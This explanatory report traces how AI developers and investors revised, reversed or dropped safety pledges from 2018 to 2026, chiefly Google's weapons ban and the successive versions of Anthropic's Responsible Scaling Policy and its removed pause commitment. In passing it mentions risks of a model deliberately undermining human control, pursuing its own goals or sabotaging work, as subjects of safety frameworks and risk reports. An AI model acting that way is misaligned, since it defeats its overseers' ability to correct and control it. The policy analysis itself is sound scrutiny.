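# How AI companies and investors have changed their positions on AI safety and Responsible AI commitments

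## What companies and investors promised, and what counts as a change of position

Since 2018, the companies that build advanced AI and some of their investors have made public promises about how they will build and fund it. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI weapons. In 2023, a group of venture capital firms signed a pledge on Responsible AI, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic removed that promise in 2026. Nearly all of these commitments were voluntary, and many have since changed. Companies tend to call such a change an update, while critics tend to call it a broken promise, and either description can be wrong. Judging which one fits requires knowing who made the promise, what it covered and what its wording left open.

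### The companies and their backers

Five developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time) made most of the promises relevant here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, makes Gemini. The other two are Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has a panel of reviewers grade the five companies on safety. In July 2026, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta came fourth, and xAI failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

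Microsoft and Amazon both develop their own AI models and have invested billions in other developers, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. They also rent computing power to the companies they back, so if one of those companies stops training, its backer may lose revenue as well as time. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, a direct rival.

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and have the most influence before they invest. Institutional investors such as pension funds and asset managers hold shares on behalf of savers, mostly in listed companies like Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. Their votes at annual meetings give them some influence over a company but rarely control of it.

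### What a pause could stop

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until the network predicts the data well. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and software or people score the attempts. Developers then adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They test the model throughout this process and may release it at the end.

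A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing more capable models, and it can happen at several points in this sequence. A company that halts pretraining can still improve its existing model through RL, and one that halts an RL run can still pretrain its next model. Delaying a release is different because it keeps the model from customers, while the company's own engineers may still use it, perhaps to help build its successor. If a company promises to "pause" without naming a stage, it is largely unclear which of these activities it would stop.

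OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows how much the stage matters. On 7 August, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack capabilities in its coming model Astra and would pause some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A broader slowdown followed eleven days later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed it to the Astra evidence and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In 2026, the companies used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it.

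Accounts differ in how broadly they describe OpenAI's training pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote of a pause in "frontier training efforts". ABC News' headline was *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, described a pause only in the company's largest RL run. These accounts are compatible, but Heath's wording implies a much broader pause than Voss's.

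### AI safety and Responsible AI

Responsible AI is a broad label for governance, transparency, testing and fairness in building and using AI. AI safety, as frontier developers use the phrase, mostly means preventing severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. A lending system that turns down applicants from one ethnic group is a failure of Responsible AI but does not risk catastrophe. Responsible AI and AI safety both include testing before release, and Google uses "AI responsibility" to cover safety, security and ethics.

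The distinction matters because a company can strengthen one and weaken the other, even on the same day, as Google did on 4 February 2025. Google's blog post *Responsible AI*, by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced a fuller Frontier Safety Framework. The framework added recommendations for protecting models against theft, a procedure for preventing misuse, and an approach to the risk that a system deliberately undermines human control. The same post announced new AI Principles that no longer included the ban on weapons. Anyone tracking only catastrophic risk would have recorded progress and missed the removal of the ban.

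### Who can change a promise, and at what cost

Principles are the least binding kind of commitment. Management writes them and can change them quickly without a regulator's approval. Any backlash comes from staff, customers and the press.

A frontier safety framework is more specific. In it, a company publishes rules that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it says it will require. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three early frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that they included conditions for halting development when safeguards could not manage the risk. It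 also found that developers might update the policies as they learned more.

So the company still decides what its framework says, and it can be unclear who inside the company makes that decision. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The institute has long campaigned for stricter rules, but anyone can check the gaps it lists against the published texts. Changing a framework is becoming more burdensome, though, because US and EU law has begun to attach duties to it.

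A company cannot alone rewrite the shared text of a pledge to a government, such as the 2023 commitments to the White House. It can stop acting on the pledge, though, and a government that never turned it into law can do little except complain. In October 2025, by contrast, OpenAI signed a memorandum with an official who had the power to enforce it, California's attorney general, in order to restructure its business. One term set a one-year deadline for the OpenAI Foundation to appoint another director who does not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades the company harshly. The page calls the appointment the bare minimum, which may be fair, but OpenAI met the term.

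Positions on bills are probably the easiest promises to change, since a company needs only a letter from its policy team. They are also the easiest to misread, because legislators amend bills, and a company that opposed one draft and supports the next may not have changed its views. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, but this shows only OpenAI's position on one text in September 2026. The same article described talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Hassabis had proposed one that July, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Depending on who controlled it, such a body could give each company less control over writing its own commitments.

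How easily an investor can abandon a pledge unnoticed depends on the type of investor. The partners of a venture capital firm can sign a pledge and later ignore it without telling anyone. A pension fund's trustees can rewrite its voting policy, but its votes at company meetings often leave a public record, so a change is harder to hide.

### Reversal, revision, breach and lapse

A reversal replaces a public position with one that conflicts with it. A revision is a change to a commitment's text made through a procedure the commitment allows. A single change can be both. For example, a company that reserves the right to amend its rules and then changes "we will not" to "we may" has revised its rules and reversed its position. Neither term implies a direction, so a company that fought regulation and now asks for it has also reversed its position.

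Companies usually defend a weaker framework as a revision. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". The companies can answer that their frameworks always allowed amendment. That is a fair answer to a charge of cheating, but it does not show that the revised commitments are sensible. Revisions can also go unnoticed. In April 2025 OpenAI removed a provision from its Preparedness Framework without recording the removal in the document's change log, according to the Longterm Wiki.

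A company breaches a commitment when it acts against it while it is still in force, so the order of events matters. Suppose a company has promised a safety test, releases a model without it on Monday and deletes the promise on Tuesday. It has breached the commitment and then revised it. If it had deleted the promise on Monday and released the model on Tuesday, there would be no breach, though the public would get the same untested model. The Midas Project, a watchdog, tracks changes and violations on one dashboard, and reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments tend not to hold when they conflict with releasing a model. That may well be true, but violations and revisions are evidence about different things, namely whether a company follows its rules and how long those rules last.

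A commitment lapses when its maker stops acting on it or maintaining it without withdrawing it. For example, a yearly report may stop appearing, or a signature may remain on a website that no one updates. Lapses are hard to date because no specific event marks them.

None of these terms fits a conditional commitment whose condition was not met. If a company promises to pause provided its rivals do, and they don't, it can carry on without breaking its promise. But the condition has to be in the original promise. A company that promises to pause unconditionally and adds "if our competitors do" three years later has changed its promise, even if it has good reasons.

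### Google's AI Principles, 2018 and 2025

In 2018 Google was supplying the Pentagon with AI to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees petitioned against it in April and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). On 7 June Google published its AI Principles.

Google listed four kinds of AI it would "not design or deploy". The first was technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The second was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help injure them. The other two were technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" and those whose purpose violated international law and human rights. Google added that it would continue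 other military work, including cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards", and in the next paragraph promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". A later copy, Google's *AI Principles*, ends the list with a warning that it "may evolve".

Google removed its list of excluded uses on 4 February 2025, and *Our AI Principles* no longer names any. It instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", meant to keep the work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google also commits to building AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

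Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons in their post. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and standards bodies had published common principles. They also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security". The argument from common standards is weak on weapons, because the US risk-management framework that the post cites is a method for handling risk and does not ban them. The national security argument is relevant to weapons, but Hassabis and Manyika never made the connection openly. According to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), when AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the post, which did not mention the dropped promises.

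Human rights organizations sharply criticized Google's reversal. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called the decision a "dangerous precedent". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) concluded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law, but acknowledged that the old principles had given Google's workers something to cite.

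Google's 2025 wording reverses its position on weapons. Google may now accept a lawful contract for a missile-guidance system if it judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, whereas the 2018 wording required it to refuse. Google never announced any wish to build weapons, but this is still a reversal because it dropped its commitment to refuse such work. The change on surveillance is smaller and is better described as a weakening, because spying that violates international norms would be hard to reconcile with the new promise about international law.

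Google's decision to end its ban on AI weapons was also a revision, though barely. Google had reserved the right to adapt and specified no procedure for doing so, so any announcement would have satisfied the terms. Saying that a list "may evolve" suggests adding to it and refining it more than deleting the whole list, but nobody outside the company had standing to insist on that reading. Human Rights Watch correctly called the decision "unilateral" in BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*.

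*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, has "Breaking Promise" in its headline. That seems fair in the ordinary sense, since Google promised not to build AI weapons after a staff revolt in 2018 and later withdrew the promise. But withdrawing a commitment is different from breaching it. Showing a breach would require an act from before February 2025, and the most likely candidate is probably Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. The case would depend on whether general-purpose tools count as technology whose "implementation" is to injure people. The change was not a lapse, because Google posted a dated notice of the update. It was not a failed condition either, because the 2018 weapons ban had no condition about rivals or geopolitics, and Google raised competition only when it dropped the ban.

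OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta moved before Google, loosening their usage policies during 2024 to allow use by US defence and intelligence agencies, as Computer Weekly noted. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But that February it had withdrawn from a $100 million contest to build drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review, so it still exercises some restraint case by case.

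The 2018 wording might not have blocked the Gemini deal, since the model's principal purpose is not to injure people. But by then employees had less leverage over such decisions. Close to 600 of them, and later about a thousand, signed a letter of protest, and Google did not give way. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, attributed the staff's weaker position partly to layoffs; a former employee also told her that Google had shut many of the internal mailing lists people used to organise. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over the company's military contracts.

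### Main changes, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Company | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Rules out AI for weapons and certain surveillance | Kelleher |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Open their models to US defence and intelligence agencies | Computer Weekly |
| February 2025 | Google | Removes the list of ruled-out uses | Fortune |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removes a provision from its Preparedness Framework | Longterm Wiki |
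| February 2026 | Anthropic | Weakens its Responsible Scaling Policy | Voss |
| April 2026 | Google | Allows classified Pentagon use of Gemini for any lawful purpose | Tom's Hardware |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses some work on Astra | Constantin |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses some frontier training | Heath |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Backs the federal FRONTIER Act | Rubio-Licht |

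## Anthropic's promise to pause training and its removal in 2026

Anthropic made its promise to pause training in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a much more elaborate document than the list of principles that contained Google's one-line weapons ban. The policy included tests, deadlines and an amendment procedure, so outsiders can follow what happened to the promise version by version. Anthropic published the first version on 19 September 2023 and had issued eight more by July 2026. It kept the promise through three revisions and removed it in the fourth, version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

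### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) confined the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help much with, for example, building a biological weapon. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

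Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures addressed the risks of merely possessing a model, mainly that someone would steal its weights, and Anthropic had to have them in place before it trained a model at that level. Deployment measures addressed misuse by people with access, and Anthropic needed them before it put the model to use. For ASL-3, security had to be strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights, and states could do so only at significant expense. Deployment required, among other things, that world-class experts spend dozens of hours on each topic trying and failing to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

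Anthropic also needed to detect when a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability. It promised to test models every three months and each time their "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique. Anthropic aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Because the interval between tests was smaller than this buffer, a model should not have been able to reach the dangerous level between two tests. For example, if that level were at 600 units of effective compute, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that did not trigger them at 99 would be tested again by 396, still well below 600.

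If a test indicated that a model was close to the next level, Anthropic would activate that level's containment measures and continue training, provided the measures were ready. Otherwise it had to pause training and find out whether the test was right. If the test was wrong, Anthropic could write new tests, amend the policy and resume. If the model really was close to the next level, training had to stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and convene its executives to decide whether to delete them.

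These steps are the basis for the sentence people usually quote, in which Anthropic wrote in bold that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its next models if its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. The "and/or" gave Anthropic little room to choose between the two, because a lack of containment measures stopped training, while a lack of deployment measures only delayed release. Anthropic also defined "scaling" broadly, as increasing a system's capabilities through more computing power or better algorithms, so it could hardly have argued that a reinforcement learning run didn't count.

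The policy's instruction to pause is explicit, but Anthropic described it more softly in the announcement, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the necessary safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the UK government, repeats the sentence almost word for word.

Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep using the models they already had. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. But Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, and nobody outside the company could order it to pause training.

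### The exception for reckless rivals

Anthropic could amend the policy if its board approved after consulting the Trust, and it had to publish any change before acting on it. It expected most changes to be incremental. The 2023 text also included an emergency exception. Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and if AI would help defend against it. Anthropic would first consult government authorities, and it would explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

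An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards fell far short of that description. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the catastrophic risk of other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It said the reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom."

Anthropic added the clause about rivals thirteen months later, in version 2.0. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the clause said Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that event, Anthropic would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

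The date of this clause matters to the later dispute. Williams and Freund write that the pause commitment "has always been conditional", although their own footnote shows how narrow the 2023 exception was. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, has also said that Anthropic always had language allowing for rivals who did not keep similar commitments. That describes the policy well from October 2024 onwards, but before then a competitor's carelessness did not excuse Anthropic from pausing unless the competitor was bringing on a global catastrophe.

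### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and reorganised the policy around Capability Thresholds, each with its own Required Safeguards. "AI Safety Level" (ASL) now referred to a set of safeguards instead of a kind of model. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development, a capability the 2023 policy had mentioned only as a possible part of ASL-4.

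Anthropic also loosened several rules. A model that could replicate itself at the level described in 2023 would now trigger further tests and faster preparation instead of ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It also replaced the sixfold buffer and the tests it had specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers, which is plausible, but fixed tests are also harder to dispute once the results are in.

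Anthropic had already fallen short of some of the rules it relaxed. In its log of policy updates, it admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. These breaches were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but it responded by doubling the interval between evaluations and dropping the buffer requirement.

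In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two, the lower of which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, which was meant to keep the rules ahead of the models. Anthropic said it did so because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

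Version 2.2 is the clearest case of a requirement loosened shortly before a release. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to guard against, and the amendment extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the kind of biological attack the standard addressed would involve many people with access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

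The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier. Karnofsky has since acknowledged that some people understood the standard to require protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available. So the amendment may have spared Anthropic a choice between delaying the model and releasing it without meeting the standard.

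Even then, the main promise remained in place. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would keep the risks acceptable.

### What Anthropic removed and added in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a complete rewrite that removes both that sentence and the general commitment to pause. It also drops the series of future safety levels and now uses "ASL" only for safeguards on existing models. "Catastrophe" now refers to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", where Anthropic previously defined it by thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

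The new policy centres on a table that compares what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals with what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and they can differ greatly from its own plans. For models that could significantly help an expert-backed team to make new biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or exploit stolen weights. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to apply its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share its findings with policymakers.

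Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, as Williams and Freund stress, and that matters for anyone worried about Claude as it was in February 2026. But the pause commitment covered future models, and Anthropic now promises much less for those.

Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out one of the thresholds it dropped. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models at that level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with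 a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Replacing the threshold as models approached it looks bad, though the sabotage report makes it harder to claim that Anthropic was avoiding the subject.

In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) and policy. The first goals included "moonshot" research projects on security and a complete record of important AI development work, which AI would search for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic says that the goals are "not hard commitments", that it will openly grade its progress, and that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. By 2 April it had launched the moonshot projects and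 replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report has to cover all its public models, and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explain whether the benefits justify the dangers. If Anthropic finds the risk from the industry's models high and goes ahead partly because rivals would impose that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation, and get explicit approval from the board and the Trust. This keeps some of the 2024 clause on rivals, which also required Anthropic to admit the danger and argue for regulation.

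Outside experts have to review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that has crossed the new research threshold) and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and can publish criticism as long as they reveal no confidential information. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this fairly strong form of review, though it was running pilots.

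### When Anthropic must still delay a model

The remaining commitments to delay are in Appendix A of the policy, which concerns competitors. They apply only to highly capable models.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
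| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk | To delay as needed until its own overall risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
| Any other situation | No promise to delay |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, but says it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

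The commitments do not cover probably the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Uncertainty used to favour a pause, because the 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop training while it investigated a warning sign. It now favours continuing, because under Appendix A Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments that do not depend on competitors.

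Readers noticed the gap, and in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2 April 2026), Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Anthropic says this only clarified that it was already free to pause, and every company has that freedom. Version 3.2 (29 April) made a more substantial change by letting the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, which only management could do before, and by requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers.

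The next two versions changed the thresholds. In version 3.3, of 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. To reach it, a model must now be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give significant help to a capable team. Anthropic raised the level of ability required but lowered the level of harm, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it.

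Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. A model meets the definition if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic now specifies that the pace must also be double the fastest sustained rate it has observed. The second threshold would therefore not be met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic wants to capture the start of a runaway acceleration rather than a steady trend. But Appendix A and the compulsory outside review both depend on this definition, so the change could postpone both.

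The same version requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. It also narrows the group entitled to see the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) judged its first policy a partial success. It said that the ASL-3 requirement had led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU had begun to require such documents. Anthropic based its case for dropping the pause on the parts of the policy that had not worked.

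Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Yet the tests do not show that the risk is high, and a large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. This is good evidence that a pause would have persuaded fewer people than Anthropic once hoped, but weaker evidence against pausing as a precaution. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, at what it calls reasonable cost, while still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold.

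Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had counted on government help at the higher levels, where it thinks no company can provide the necessary safeguards alone. For example, it cites RAND's finding that security at level 5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible". That finding supports changing any promise that would require level 5. But Anthropic also moved level 4 from its commitments to its recommendations, and the finding doesn't show that level 4 is impossible. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed programmes in the time it expects to have unless it slowed down drastically, perhaps for years.

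The main disagreement is over whether Anthropic should be willing to slow down drastically. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". The argument also holds only if a frontier model in Anthropic's hands reduces the total risk by more than Anthropic's participation in the race adds to it. That may be true, but any developer that thinks well of itself can make the same claim, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

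Karnofsky gives politics less weight than the announcement does. He thinks the poor prospects for regulation were already clear, and he presents the rewrite mainly as a way to fix a badly designed policy. He argues that people at Anthropic were under great pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have forced the company to stop. He does not think they made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure himself.

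This is a serious problem with every policy in which a company evaluates its own models and is penalized for a bad result. Anthropic solved it by removing the penalty. It could instead have had someone else do the evaluation, but version 3.0 moves only slightly in that direction. Karnofsky is cautious about outside review because it is untested, and because an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage while Anthropic, with secrets to keep, struggled to respond in public.

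Anthropic says it considered keeping the promise and defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply with them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That would have been worse than removing the promise, because the policy would still have contained it without it constraining the company.

### The Pentagon dispute

In the same weeks, Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude. Despite the timing, there are reasons to doubt that the two were connected. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared. Dropping the pause also would not have given the Pentagon the freedom it wanted, because the Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, while Anthropic's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models. Neither the new policy nor the announcement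 mentioned the dispute. It is not publicly known whether the dispute affected the date of publication or the board's willingness to approve the change.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics of Anthropic cite what its staff used to say about the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an old exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions "are very clear", quoted the relevant sentence in bold and called such criticism lazy. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers.

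Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines were and never said that they would not move. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he is surprised to have seen so few specific accounts of who promised what, and of who made important decisions because of those promises. Habryka's conversations were private, so outsiders cannot check them. Hubinger's words are on record, and his reading of them is possible, but someone who heard "commits to pausing" would not naturally take it to mean "until we change the document". The best evidence is the policy itself, in which Anthropic used the word "commit" and promised to arrange its finances for a pause.

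Mowshowitz's main complaint is about trust. He thinks that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and that withdrawing it has made future agreements harder, both among AI developers and with governments. He concludes that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also sees a pattern, because many people had earlier come to believe that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and when it did, they were told it had never promised not to.

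Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had wrongly predicted the political environment and was trying to work out which firm commitments would have the most leverage in the actual one. Habryka answered that a commitment is not firm if whoever makes it is experimenting with different ones. He has a point, although Mowshowitz's phrase goes too far. Anthropic has committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections, publishing Risk Reports and delaying in two situations, and outsiders can check at least the reports. Mowshowitz also wrote that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

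The critics generally do not want Anthropic to honour the old policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should still be held accountable for breaking its promises. Mowshowitz also prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach later. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but reached a similar position after a closer look. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later invoked the exception for rivals, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

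Williams and Freund also see drawbacks to removing the promise. A developer that has promised to pause risks a scandal if it releases a dangerous model, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable danger would cause the same alarm. Other companies may also drop such promises without adopting the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. And if no company can be expected to stop alone, they think Anthropic should lobby harder than it does for rules that would stop everyone. Karnofsky responds to the worry about imitation by arguing that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy anyway, so little is lost when companies admit it. If he is right, Anthropic's 2023 promise was never much of a safeguard.

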